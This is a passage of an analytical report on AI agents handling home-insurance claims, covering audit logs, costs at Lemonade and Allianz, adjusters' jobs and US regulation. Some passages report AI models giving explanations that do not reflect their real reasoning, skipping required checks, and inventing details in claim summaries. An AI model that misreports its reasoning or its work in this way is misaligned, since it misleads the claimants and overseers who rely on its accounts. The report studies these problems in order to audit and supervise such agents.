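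Errors in inferring race can also exaggerate a gap between groups. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were 2.66 dollars a month higher than white voters' when the study used self-reported race, and 3.42 dollars higher when it used inferred race. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to 1.71 dollars, but both the errors and the premiums depended on neighbourhood. For example, the method is more likely to label a white voter as Black in a mostly Black area, and the area's premium then counts towards the Black average. Storm damage also varies by neighbourhood, so an insurer can't assume that its own estimate of a gap is too low.

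*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a LinkedIn measurement system that uses the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single label. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the paper lists biased estimates and narrow racial categories among the method's limitations.

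An insurer can also ask a random sample of customers to volunteer their race after their claims close, and keep the answers out of the claims system. It can also run paired claims that differ only in the name or the suburb. If the outcomes differ, that is direct evidence of unequal treatment. However, paired claims can't reveal every cause of unequal outcomes. If one group is less likely to keep receipts, a strict demand for receipts will hurt that group even though the agents treat identical files identically. An Australian insurer would probably have to rely on these checks because BISG uses US census data.

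### The record of a decision

If Laura disputes a decision months later, the insurer has to reconstruct it. Running the agents again isn't enough, because the same model can give a different answer and the power company may have corrected its records since. The insurer therefore has to save the evidence when it makes the decision.

| What to save | What it helps establish |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the customer sent, with the time of arrival | What evidence the system had |
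| The policy schedule and the version of the wording | Whether the system applied the right terms |
| The versions of the model, instructions, rules and thresholds | Which other claims the same fault affected |
| Every request to a tool and the result it returned | Whether the record was wrong or an agent misread it |
| Each agent's findings and the payment calculation | Where the error began |
| What the reviewer saw, opened and changed | Whether a person checked the decision |
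| The payment and the letter to the customer | What the insurer decided and told her |

Suppose the outage record showed three hours on the night of the storm and now shows 20 hours. Without the saved result, the insurer can't tell whether an agent misread the record or read it accurately before the power company corrected it.

The log should also show which steps the agents skipped. When Anand and colleagues tested six models on 285 tasks with written procedures, 76% of the failed checks involved a required tool call that was missing or had the wrong details. Code can compare each claim's log with a list of required steps and block a refusal if the agents never requested the outage record.

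### Why a written explanation isn't proof

An agent's written reasons for a decision belong in the record, but they don't prove how the agent reached it. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not match the process behind the decision.

In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than 50,000 dollars and cited occupation as the dominant factor. The model reversed its prediction when the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced but kept the occupation the same. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Overall, however, the paper concludes that models' explanations do help predict what they will do.

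An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes that would reverse their own decisions. But guiding models with a rationale brought their explanations closer to human reasoning and further from the models' actual behaviour.

An insurer can test an explanation by changing the evidence it cites. If the agents cite the power company's notice of a deliberate cut as the reason for refusing a claim, the insurer can remove the notice and run the claim again to see whether the decision changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applied similar checks to alerts about possible money laundering. When a system with these checks built in named a change that would reverse the outcome, the change did so 58% of the time, compared with 41% for a system that only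 retrieved evidence.

This test doesn't work when a claim fails for several independent reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines this problem in explanations of denied requests. Suppose Laura's policy had lapsed and the power company had also cut the supply on purpose. Removing the notice would not change the decision, so the notice would seem irrelevant even though it was enough to block payment. A letter that mentioned only the deliberate cut would be accurate, but Laura might spend a week getting proof that the company was making storm damage safe, then be refused again because her policy had lapsed. If ordinary code combines the answers to the policy's rules, it can list every rule that blocks payment, and the refusal letter should include them all.

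## Speed, cost and customer outcomes at other insurers

Laura needs an insurer that pays the right amount quickly. Outside Project Nemo, published figures from two insurers and a software vendor cover speed and cost far better than correctness. The insurers are Allianz, for its German pet insurance, and Lemonade (2026), which sells renters, home, pet and car insurance. The vendor is LUMIQ, an Indian company that sells AI systems to insurers and banks.

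| Deployment | Claims | Degree of autonomy | Published figure | Who published it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allianz, Germany | Pet | Automatic payment, perhaps with automatic reductions | 49.7% of claims fully automated in 2025 | The insurer, March 2026 |
| Lemonade, United States and Europe | Renters, home, pet and car | Automatic payment of some claims | Handling costs at 5% of premium | The insurer, July 2026 |
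| LUMIQ's ClaimsCone 360 | Motor first | Automatic payment, with other claims going to an adjuster | About 30% of simple claims settled straight through | The vendor, December 2026 |

None of these figures covers home or contents claims alone.

### Allianz's German pet claims

In the process Allianz describes, the customer uploads a document such as a vet's invoice, and software converts the image into text. AI models then compare fields such as the invoice date and the policy number with the policy data. Allianz pays simple claims within a few hours.

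Pet claims are much easier to automate than food claims because a vet's invoice gives the treatment, date and price in one document that the customer didn't write. Laura writes her own list of spoiled food, and the insurer needs a separate record to confirm the power cut. The 49.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many contents claims an insurer could automate.

The figure is also a share of claims, not of the money paid out. If the automated claims averaged 80 euros and the others 400, the system would handle half the claims but only about a sixth of the money. The wait of a few hours applies only to simple claims. If half of all customers waited six hours and the rest eight days, the average wait would still be about four days.

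Allianz doesn't say whether the system can reduce or refuse a claim by itself. If it can pay only 260 euros of a 300-euro invoice without human review, then reductions are fully automated as well as payments. Allianz has updated its privacy notices to explain when it may handle a case without a person.

### Lemonade's handling costs

Lemonade advertises that it processes claims instantly, but it is unclear what share of them it settles without a person. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025) doesn't give this figure. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor Day 2024 summary* mentions an automation rate above 50%, but that rate is for customer service, not claims.

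Lemonade publishes its loss adjustment expense ratio, which is the cost of handling claims as a share of earned premium. The ratio fell from 13% in the third quarter of 2022 to 7% in the third quarter of 2025, and Lemonade reported a record low of 5% for the second quarter of 2026. Its highlights for the third quarter of 2026 don't include the ratio. Carrier Management (2025) also reported the 7% figure but took it from the shareholder letter, so it isn't independent confirmation.

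Multiplying the ratio by the premium gives the amount Lemonade spent on handling claims.

| Quarter | Earned premium, million dollars | Ratio | Implied handling cost, million dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2022 | About 145 | 13% | About 19 |
| Q3 2023 | 173 | 11% | 19 |
| Q3 2024 | 213 | 9% | 19 |
| Q3 2025 | 275 | 7% | 19 |
| Q2 2026 | About 340 | 5% | About 17 |

The first and last premium figures are estimates based on the annual value of the policies in force. Lemonade also rounds the ratio to a whole percent, so the costs could be off by one or two million dollars, and the apparent drop in 2026 may be due only to rounding.

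Lemonade's claims-handling costs barely changed over the first three years while its premium nearly doubled. The company calls claims handling a "near-fixed expense" and expects the ratio of these costs to premium to halve again by the time the business next doubles in size. It could achieve that by keeping its spending on claims handling at about 19 million dollars a quarter.

### Why the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of AI

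The ratio depends on three quantities:

Loss adjustment expense ratio = claims per policy × handling cost per claim ÷ premium per policy

With 0.2 claims per policy, a handling cost of 140 dollars per claim and a premium of 400 dollars, the ratio is 7%. If the insurer raises the premium to 440 dollars, the ratio falls to about 6.4%, even though the number of claims per policy and the cost of handling each one have not changed.

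Lemonade's premium per customer has risen by a similar amount. It rose from 403 dollars in the third quarter of 2025 to 433 dollars in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coverager's *Lemonade reports Q2 2026 results* (2026). By the third quarter it had reached 440 dollars, according to Zacks' *Compared to Estimates, Lemonade (LMND) Q3 Earnings* (2026). The rise to 433 dollars alone would lower a ratio of 7% to about 6.5%, roughly a quarter of the fall from 7% to 5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because some customers pay more after buying a second policy, which brings its own claims.

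The ratio also depends on the number of claims. If mild weather cut claims in the example from 0.2 to 0.16 per policy, the ratio would drop from 7% to 5.6%. Lemonade's 5% comes from a second quarter and its earlier figures from third quarters, so part of the difference could be seasonal.

The ratio can also rise when each claim costs less to handle. In Benzinga's *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said that letting customers' own AI agents deal with the company would reduce its cost to serve them. If such agents cut the handling cost in the example by a quarter, to 105 dollars, but made filing so easy that claims rose to 0.3 per policy, the ratio would rise to 7.9%.

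Higher premiums can't explain the fall to 7% in 2025. Lemonade reports that its claims volume grew more than 2.5-fold over those three years, faster than its premium. If "volume" means the number of claims, the average cost of handling one fell by about 60%, since total spending hardly changed. The average claim may also have become simpler, which would lower that cost too.

Pet insurance is now Lemonade's largest line. MarketBeat's *Lemonade Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports more than $500 million of in-force pet premium, about 38% of the total. Suppose an insurer handles 50 home claims at a cost of $400 each and 50 pet claims at $40 each. If pet claims grow to 200, total claims grow 2.5-fold and the average handling cost falls from $220 to $112, even though neither kind of claim has become cheaper to handle.

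In this example, total handling costs rise by 27%, while Lemonade's stayed roughly flat. A shift towards pet insurance therefore can't be the whole explanation unless Lemonade also had fewer expensive claims. That is possible, because the company has been declining to renew policies that fail its underwriting criteria, and some of those may have produced expensive claims.

Lemonade denies that the improvement is a "quirk of product mix". It says the ratio improved materially in renters, home, pet and car insurance, and it charts home, pet and car separately, starting in the third quarter of 2023. This breakdown by product is its best evidence that the change in products isn't the main cause. But each product's ratio still depends on its price, and the chart leaves out the first of the three years.

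If handling a typical claim did become much cheaper, language models may be only part of the reason. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so older automation probably contributed more to the fall from 13% to 11% by the third quarter of 2023. A growing insurer also spreads the cost of managers and existing software over more claims.

The ratio may leave out some of the cost of AI, because an insurer can record engineers' pay under technology instead of claims handling. Lemonade's operating expenses apart from advertising rose from $87 million in the third quarter of 2022 to $95 million in the third quarter of 2025. If all of that increase had gone into claims software, counting it as a handling cost would raise the 2025 ratio from 7% to about 10%, which is still down from 13%. Costs recorded elsewhere therefore explain at most about half of the improvement.

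Lemonade also compares its 7% with ratios of about 9% at "many leading incumbents", which it doesn't name. An insurer with many injury claims and lawsuits will spend more per claim than one with many vet bills, whatever technology it uses. The comparison would be more useful for a single product, such as renters insurance.

The savings are modest next to Lemonade's other spending. Two percentage points of premium come to about $7 million a quarter at the company's present size. Hemenway (2026), in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*, reports that operating expenses, which exclude claims costs, rose by about $50 million in a year as the company spent more on sales and marketing.

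### A vendor's benchmarks

LUMIQ's figures are harder to assess than Lemonade's because they don't come from a named insurer. The company launched ClaimsCone 360 on 4 December 2026 with a press release. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, published the release with a notice that none of its journalists had been involved. The first available agent handles motor claims. It estimates damage from photographs, checks repair estimates against standard prices for parts and labour, then settles the claim or refers it to an adjuster.

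LUMIQ takes its performance figures from benchmarks for the Amazon Web Services software that its product is built on. According to these benchmarks, simple claims take 24 to 48 hours instead of 30 to 90 days, about 30% of them need no human decision, and claims leakage falls by 35% to 45%.

The 30-to-90-day baseline is very slow for simple claims. Allianz's food claims took roughly four to seven days before Nemo, and 48 hours would only halve a four-day wait. The 30% figure is more modest than the term "AI workforce" in the launch announcement suggests, because people still take part in about 70% of even the simple claims.

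LUMIQ also says its agents have been deciding real cases for more than a year, but the release includes no results from those cases, which would be much better evidence than the benchmarks. The company suggests that insurers first run the product in shadow mode and compare its decisions with their own adjusters', which is sensible as long as experts also check the adjusters' decisions.

### Faster and cheaper decisions can still be wrong

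Leakage counts only overpayments, so a reduction in leakage doesn't show that claims decisions have become more accurate. Suppose an insurer wrongly pays 300 of 10,000 claims. It then tightens its checks and refuses 500 more claims, including 120 of those 300. Leakage falls by 40%, in the middle of LUMIQ's range, but 380 customers don't get money that the insurer owes them. A vendor that reports lower leakage should also report the number of wrongful refusals.

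Handling costs are also an incomplete measure, because an insurer can cut them by checking claims less carefully. Lemonade's gross loss ratio, which combines claim payments and handling costs, was 62% of premium in the third quarter of 2025. Handling took 7% of premium, so payments took about 55%. If less careful checks had raised those payments by 4%, the increase would have cancelled out a two-point saving on handling. If they had instead led Lemonade to underpay claims by 4%, its reported costs would have fallen further, but customers would have received less than they were owed.

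The gross loss ratio can't show which of these happened, if either did, because it depends on storms and prices as well as on the quality of decisions. It rose to 65% in the third quarter of 2026, although Tim Bixby, the chief financial officer, said that lower-than-expected costs on earlier claims had reduced it by about two points (Benzinga's transcript).

Illinois examiners criticised Lemonade's handling of pet claims, but they looked only at the period up to September 2022, the end of the quarter in which the handling ratio was 13%. Their findings therefore can't show whether the company's decisions improved or got worse as its handling became cheaper. A new examination of the same kind would help answer that, especially if it also sampled refused claims.

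An insurer's average claim time can mislead if it combines payments and refusals. Suppose 80 of 100 customers wait five days for a payment and 20 wait five days for a refusal. If the insurer starts refusing claims instantly, the average wait falls from five days to four, but nobody gets paid sooner. Insurers should report the two times separately, and measure payment time until the customer receives the money.

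Customers can also be satisfied with a wrong decision. Laura may be delighted to receive 150 dollars within an hour and never learn that the insurer owed her 250. Audit results and the number of successful complaints are better evidence of correctness, but neither Allianz's account of its pet claims nor Lemonade's shareholder letter includes them. Allianz's account presents customers' trust as the foundation of the company's AI strategy but includes no survey of whether customers trust automated decisions.

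### What a fair comparison would need

An insurer can't learn much by comparing the claims its system settles with the claims its staff settle, because the system gets the easy ones. Suppose the system settles 600 simple claims with a 1% error rate, and staff settle 400 difficult ones with an 8% error rate. If staff would have made errors on only 0.5% of the simple claims, the system has doubled the number of errors on those claims, even though its error rate is one-eighth of theirs.

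An insurer can solve this by randomly assigning each new claim of the same type to either the automated process or a team of adjusters with the same staffing per claim. It then counts each claim in its original group, even if the system later escalates the claim. Otherwise, the system's results could look better just because it passed on every claim that might go wrong.

The insurer should measure time for both groups from the first notice of loss until the customer receives a payment or a refusal. The cost should include software, human review and the handling of later disputes. Experts should then check a random sample of decisions without knowing which process made each one, and report the results for payments and refusals separately. The insurer also has to wait several months before counting complaints, because a customer may need weeks to gather evidence.

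Speed is easy to measure because the computer already records when each claim arrives and when it is paid. If waiting times vary by about three days around the average, a trial with 16 claims in each group has a good chance of detecting a three-day improvement. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 claims in each group, and more if one storm causes many of the errors.

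If two experts each spend 20 minutes on every one of the 7,600 claims, at 60 dollars an hour, the audit costs about 300,000 dollars. That is a lot for a small insurer, but Lemonade spends about as much on handling claims every day and a half. Lemonade's shareholder letter, Allianz's account of pet claims and LUMIQ's press release contain no comparison of this kind.

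## Effects on adjusters' jobs and skills

Insurers and vendors often say that AI agents free adjusters for difficult claims. In Allianz's account of Laura's claim, Thomas Baach of Allianz Technology says that automating "the small stuff" leaves staff more time for "the big stuff". Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports a similar promise from CLARA Analytics, which sells agents for injury claims. In the same article, another vendor, Cozmo AI, says its "AI employees" cut the cost of a property damage estimate from roughly 100–200 dollars to less than 50.

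When an agent takes over food claims, the insurer can move adjusters to other work, such as claims for flooded houses, or cut their jobs. Moving them gives customers with flooded houses more attention but leaves the wage bill unchanged, while cutting jobs saves wages but gives those customers no extra help. Staffing figures would show which of these happens, but Allianz has published none for Nemo.

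### What a storm surge saves

Suppose a storm brings 5,000 claims for spoiled food, and each takes a person 30 minutes, or 2,500 hours for all of them. If agents prepare the claims and a person reviews each one in five minutes, the reviews take about 417 hours, which is 83% less staff time.

Escalated claims reduce the saving because a person has to handle them in full after the review. They are probably harder than average, so the last column uses 45 minutes for each.

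| Share of claims escalated | Total hours at 30 minutes per escalated claim | Total hours at 45 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 417 | 417 |
| 10% | 667 | 792 |
| 20% | 917 | 1,167 |
| 40% | 1,417 | 1,917 |

The length of the review can matter even more. An insurer that promises a careful human review of every claim can't expect to save 83% of the time. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and 20% of claims then need another 30 minutes, the total is 2,167 hours and the saving falls to 13%.

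Even the full saving of 2,083 hours wouldn't eliminate many jobs. An insurer needs about 31 people to do 2,500 hours of work in ten business days, and about five to do 417 hours. The agents therefore free 26 people for two weeks, just when the insurer needs them elsewhere. But at 1,700 working hours a year, the saving equals the annual work of only 1.2 people. Without the agents, the insurer would have paid overtime, hired outside adjusters or let customers wait, rather than employ 26 extra people all year for one busy fortnight.

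If the agents saved the same number of hours on 5,000 routine claims every month, the insurer would need about 15 fewer full-time employees. The threat to jobs will therefore grow if insurers extend agents from storm claims to routine ones.

### Employment in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, updated in August 2026, counts 389,700 jobs in these occupations in 2025. The bureau projects a 6% fall to 367,900 by 2035, compared with 3% growth across all occupations. It expects AI to make adjusters more productive and notes that software can already estimate a payment from photographs of damage. More natural disasters could create some demand for adjusters in the field. The figures also cover health insurance, motor insurance and government, so they don't show how many people handle home claims.

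The projected loss averages about 2,200 jobs a year, while the bureau expects about 21,600 openings a year as people leave the occupation. Employers could therefore make the whole reduction by replacing slightly fewer of the people who leave. This would spare current adjusters and mostly hurt people trying to enter the job.

The decline could also be faster than the bureau projects. According to material published by the US National Academies, the bureau's methods suit gradual structural change, not extremely rapid change.

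Some recent figures look much worse, but news reports differ on which jobs they cover. Carrier Management (2026) writes that insurance "sector employment" fell by 21% in a year. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* reports a 21% fall only for the claims adjusting industry, in the year to May 2026. Employment across insurers and related businesses fell by 2.5%.

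The claims adjusting industry consists of firms that specialise in handling claims. Most adjusters work outside it, many of them directly for insurers. The industry had 65,700 jobs in September 2023 and lost 13,100 in the past year, according to Claims Journal (2026), which covers the same research by the job sites Glassdoor and Indeed. That loss equals about 3% of the whole occupation, or six times the average annual loss in the official projection. However, some of the people who held these jobs may not have been adjusters, and others may have moved to insurers.

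It is uncertain how much AI has contributed to the decline in job postings for adjusters. These postings are down about 55% from their post-pandemic peak, but postings in the wider labour market are also down, by 36%. The steeper fall for adjusters needs an explanation specific to claims, and AI is only one possible explanation.

The weather also affects adjusters' work. Specialist firms get much of their work from storms, and no hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025. Competition among adjusters may also hold down pay. In Claims Journal's *What's Happening in The Claims Profession* (2025), an experienced adjuster named Parker complains that the large number of newcomers drives down prices for adjusters' work.

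The figures by seniority fit the AI explanation better. Entry-level postings have fallen by nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs generally, while senior postings remain about 80% above their 2017 level. Software that takes over routine tasks would produce this pattern. But the fall in entry-level postings began more than a year before Allianz launched Nemo, so AI agents can't explain all of it.

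### Insurers that are hiring and insurers that are cutting

Claims Journal's *State Farm Says It's Adding 3,000 More Jobs in Claims Next Year* (2026) reported on 25 September that State Farm, the largest US home and car insurer, is expanding its claims staff. Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026) puts the current claims staff at 30,000 and total hiring through 2027 at about 5,500, including replacements for people who leave. The company attributes the expansion to its growth and to more complex claims, citing new vehicle technology, changing repair methods and more severe weather.

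State Farm handles nearly 11 million claims a year, or about 367 per claims employee. At that rate, 3,000 more employees could handle 1.1 million more claims. If State Farm expects a smaller increase, it must expect each claim to take more work. It has not published a forecast that would show whether it does.

State Farm is also streamlining the intake and sorting of claims and piloting an AI assistant for first notice of loss, according to Coverager's *State Farm details 'Human + Digital' strategy*. State Farm's plans show that an insurer can automate simple steps and still want more adjusters, at least while its business is growing and its claims are getting harder.

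Lemonade's business has nearly tripled in four years while its number of employees has fallen slightly, according to finanzen.at's *Lemonade* (2026), a summary of the company's November 2026 earnings call. Automation probably contributed, but the headcount includes engineers, sales staff and everyone else at the company, so it doesn't show what happened to claims jobs. Higher premiums per customer also account for part of the growth. If Lemonade wins customers from insurers that need more staff per policy, total employment can fall even if Lemonade dismisses nobody.

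The WIRED article *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that automation handled roughly 55% of Lemonade's claims by the end of 2025. It does not specify whether people also worked on those claims.

Allianz Partners, Allianz's travel and assistance business, is cutting 1,500 to 1,800 jobs in Europe and names AI as a reason. In *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, chief executive Tomas Kunzmann says the company negotiated for six months with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. The company is using severance agreements, early retirement and voluntary departures. The report doesn't include the works councils' view.

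These cuts are weak evidence about property adjusters' jobs. *Allianz Partners Australia charts growth strategy as Europe cuts 1,800 jobs* (Wood, 2026) reports that they target the roughly 14,000 call-centre roles among the unit's 22,600 employees. The unit's Australian business told Wood that it had no current plans to change its workforce because of AI, but that statement doesn't cover Allianz Australia, the separate business that uses Nemo. Bloomberg has also reported that Ergo, another German insurer, aims to cut about 1,000 positions in Germany, partly because of AI.

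Most US insurers don't plan to cut their total staff. In the latest survey by the consultancies Aon and The Jacobson Group, 49% expected to add staff over the next year and 11% expected to reduce it, according to Insurance Business. In the early 2026 survey, 7% planned reductions, according to Claims Journal's *AI May Be Tempering Insurer Hiring, New Analysis Shows* (2026). These are percentages of companies, so cuts at a few large insurers could still outweigh hiring at many small ones. The Jacobson Group's *September 2026* (2026) reports that the insurance sector lost about 75,400 jobs in the year to August.

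### Harder claims and more checking

Adjusters who keep their jobs handle a larger share of difficult claims. Suppose an adjuster spends half of an eight-hour day on 12 simple claims and the other half on four difficult ones. If AI agents take over the simple claims, she can handle eight difficult ones in the same hours, but she deals with twice as many disputed refusals and distressed customers. If her manager still measures productivity by the number of claims closed, hers would appear to halve, from 16 a day to eight.

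Adjusters also have to check what the software produces. Ahmad Jackson, who worked for a large US insurer when it introduced AI for first reports of loss, told Taylor that he and his colleagues suddenly received many misclassified claims. He also found invented details in AI summaries of claims. When he unknowingly repeated them to claimants or their lawyers, they blamed him. He later left for another insurer.

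Such corrections can use up much of the time saved. One person wrote on Glassdoor that they often spent 15 to 20 minutes correcting an AI's mistakes. In the storm example, if one claim in five needed a 15-minute correction, the reviewers' workload would rise from 417 hours to 667.

Claims Journal reports that 98% of adjusters' Glassdoor comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. People who are content with a tool have less reason to mention it in a review, so the share of adjusters who are dissatisfied is probably lower. Chris Martin, a Glassdoor economist, said that reviews become more hostile to AI when workers sense that layoffs are coming. Some of the criticism may therefore reflect fear of losing jobs more than experience with the software.

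The adjusters Taylor interviewed accept some uses of AI. Jackson finds it useful for administrative tasks such as extending a customer's car rental. Geoffrey Conrad, a claims executive in Alabama, accepts it as a tool but not as a replacement for people. His house burned down 25 years ago, and he says he needed someone to make sure his family was safe. That is a good argument for keeping people on fire claims, but a much weaker one for keeping them on claims for $250 worth of spoiled food.

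Customers don't yet seem to have suffered overall. Insurance Business cites a 2026 survey by the research company JD Power in which US property customers were more satisfied with their claims and waited less for repairs and final payment, but the survey doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

### How adjusters learn and keep their skills

New adjusters train on the kind of claims that agents handle best. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they start with small claims under an experienced colleague and move on to larger ones as they learn. A trainee handling Laura's claim would practise reading an exclusion and questioning a record, and a mistake would cost relatively little.

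In the opinion article *The Adjuster's Year Ahead*, Hashish (2026) expects adjusters to spend more time checking AI output and defending their judgments in serious injury claims. But he argues in Claims Journal that junior adjusters now get less practice than earlier generations did, because automation has left the job in place but "removed the path into it".

If insurers hired fewer trainees, a shortage of experienced adjusters would take years to appear. Suppose an insurer loses 50 experienced adjusters a year, and half its trainees leave before they can replace one. It needs to hire 100 trainees a year. If it hires only 50, it saves on wages immediately, but after several years it will start to have a shortage that grows by 25 adjusters a year. It can fill the gap by hiring from competitors only if they have kept training people.

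Experienced workers can also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image also differs greatly from reading a policy, because an adjuster can reread the policy.

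A study of pilots, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, is closer to claims work. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the plane by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position and recognising a failed instrument. An adjuster who mostly approves summaries might similarly remember how to calculate a payment but get worse at noticing that an outage record is incomplete. This risk is plausible but has not been measured. An insurer could check for it by having adjusters decide a few files each year without the agents' help.

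Insurers could also reserve some simple claims for trainees. If trainees handled 10% of the 5,000 storm claims from start to finish, at an hour each including supervision, the insurer would spend 500 hours and still keep most of the time the agents save. Trainees should decide each claim before seeing the agents' proposal, so that supervisors can compare the two. The comparison would teach the trainees and expose some of the agents' mistakes.

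## Legal duties and supervision

An insurer owes a claimant the same duties whether an adjuster or an AI agent handles the claim. The insurer must investigate fairly, decide on time, give reasons for a refusal and handle complaints, and it can't transfer these duties to a software vendor. The NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association, takes the same view of state insurance law, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), a briefing for health insurers.

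### One automated refusal

Suppose the power company cuts the supply to Laura's street to make a fallen line safe. Her policy excludes deliberate power cuts but makes an exception for this kind, so the insurer owes her 150 dollars. The agents find the exclusion but miss the exception. They refuse her claim four minutes after she files it, and nobody reviews the refusal.

| Duty | What the insurer has to do | How the refusal measures up |
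| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt handling | Decide within the deadline | Meets it easily |
| Fair handling | Make reasonable inquiries before refusing | Fails if the system never looked up why the company cut the power |
| Reasons | Give the policy term and the facts behind the refusal | Meets it in form, but the reasons are wrong |
| Complaint rights | Tell her how to challenge the decision | Meets it if the standard letter includes the details |
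| Responsibility for vendors | Correct the error, whoever built the agents | Depends on what the insurer does next |

The duty to give reasons probably helps Laura most. If the letter cites the deliberate cut and the clause that excludes it, she can reply that the company was making a fallen line safe. She would have nothing to check if the letter gave no reason beyond her policy not covering the loss. Laura doesn't need to know that the vendor exists, though the insurer may be able to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract.

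None of these five duties requires a person to make the decision, so a correct automated refusal with clear reasons could satisfy them all. Whether a person has to take part depends on the country and sometimes on the kind of insurance.

### US claims law and the Model Bulletin

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Most have a claims-practices law based on the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The model act lists practices such as refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation and failing to explain a denial promptly and accurately. An insurer violates it by doing one of these things flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, or often enough to indicate a general business practice.

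An adjuster who misreads an exclusion once would rarely meet that test, but an agent could meet it in an evening if it misread the same exclusion for every customer on a street that had lost power. Its logs would record each refusal.

States add their own requirements. California gives an insurer 40 days from receiving proof of a claim to accept or deny it. If the insurer denies the claim, it must list every ground, with the facts and law behind each, and tell the customer that she can ask the state's insurance department to review the denial.

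In many states, only the regulator can enforce the claims-practices law. A customer can still sue for breach of contract and, in some cases, for bad faith, but few people would sue over 150 dollars.

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems. The bulletin calls for a written program to govern AI, with stricter controls where the possible harm to consumers is greater. One factor it lists is how far people take part in the final decision. It also tells insurers to check their vendors' systems and to seek contract terms that allow audits. The bulletin is guidance, so a regulator would still rely on the claims-practices law to penalise Laura's insurer for an unfair refusal.

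About 24 states had adopted the bulletin by March 2026, according to the same Mondaq briefing. In April, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reported an NAIC representative's estimate that about half the states had adopted it "in full or in part". A later review on Mondaq also put the number at roughly half, so adoption seems to have slowed. Claims law gives claimants in the other states the same protection, but their regulators have not issued the same written expectations about AI.

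The NAIC is also working on a framework for overseeing the companies that supply insurers with data and models, including those for claims and fraud detection. According to the Mondaq review, this could lead to a model law in 2026 or 2027. Insurers would remain accountable for the models they use.

### The questions examiners ask

The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement gives state examiners a set of questions about how insurers use AI. Its four optional parts cover the number and uses of a company's AI systems, its governance program, its high-risk models and the data behind them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the supplement isn't a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

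NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, an August 2026 draft, includes several questions relevant to an insurer that uses AI for food claims. For systems that affect consumers directly, it asks whether there is a human in the loop, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Answers to the last question could give regulators the staffing figures that Allianz and most other insurers have not published, but regulators would keep the answers confidential.

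Twelve states tested the questions in a pilot. Silverstein (2026), in *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot ran from March to September 2026, according to NAIC minutes. A state could make participation compulsory, but Silverstein had heard that some regulators were assuring companies that regulators would not use the answers to check compliance.

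Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) reports that some states in the test put the questions to insurers as part of an examination, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. An insurer answering under examination has more reason to be careful, so the answers from different states may not be comparable.

The same account describes a presentation at the August meeting that gave five considerations for judging an AI system's risk: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the insurer can reconstruct what the system did, how quickly its behaviour can change, and how much the insurer depends on outside companies. A food claim is low-risk on the first consideration but could be high-risk on the last two if the agents run on a rented language model that the vendor updates without warning.

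After the pilot, the NAIC revised the questions over two more rounds of comments. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the second round ended on 30 October and drew more than 20 letters. Version 7.0 added three considerations for examiners checking whether human review is real.

Examiners should first consider whether the reviewer has the authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, and whether overrides actually happen and leave a record. A reviewer who can only approve Laura's refusal or send it back to the same agents lacks that authority.

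Examiners should then assess the reviewer's competence, meaning whether they have the experience and qualifications to evaluate the AI tool's performance. The reviewer needs to understand the tool as well as claims. An adjuster may know the cover for spoiled food well but not know that the weather agent can confirm a storm without checking whether the house lost power.

The third consideration is whether the review is designed to allow effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that it works, using measures such as override and escalation rates. Override rates are ambiguous, so results from testing reviewers with planted errors would be much better evidence.

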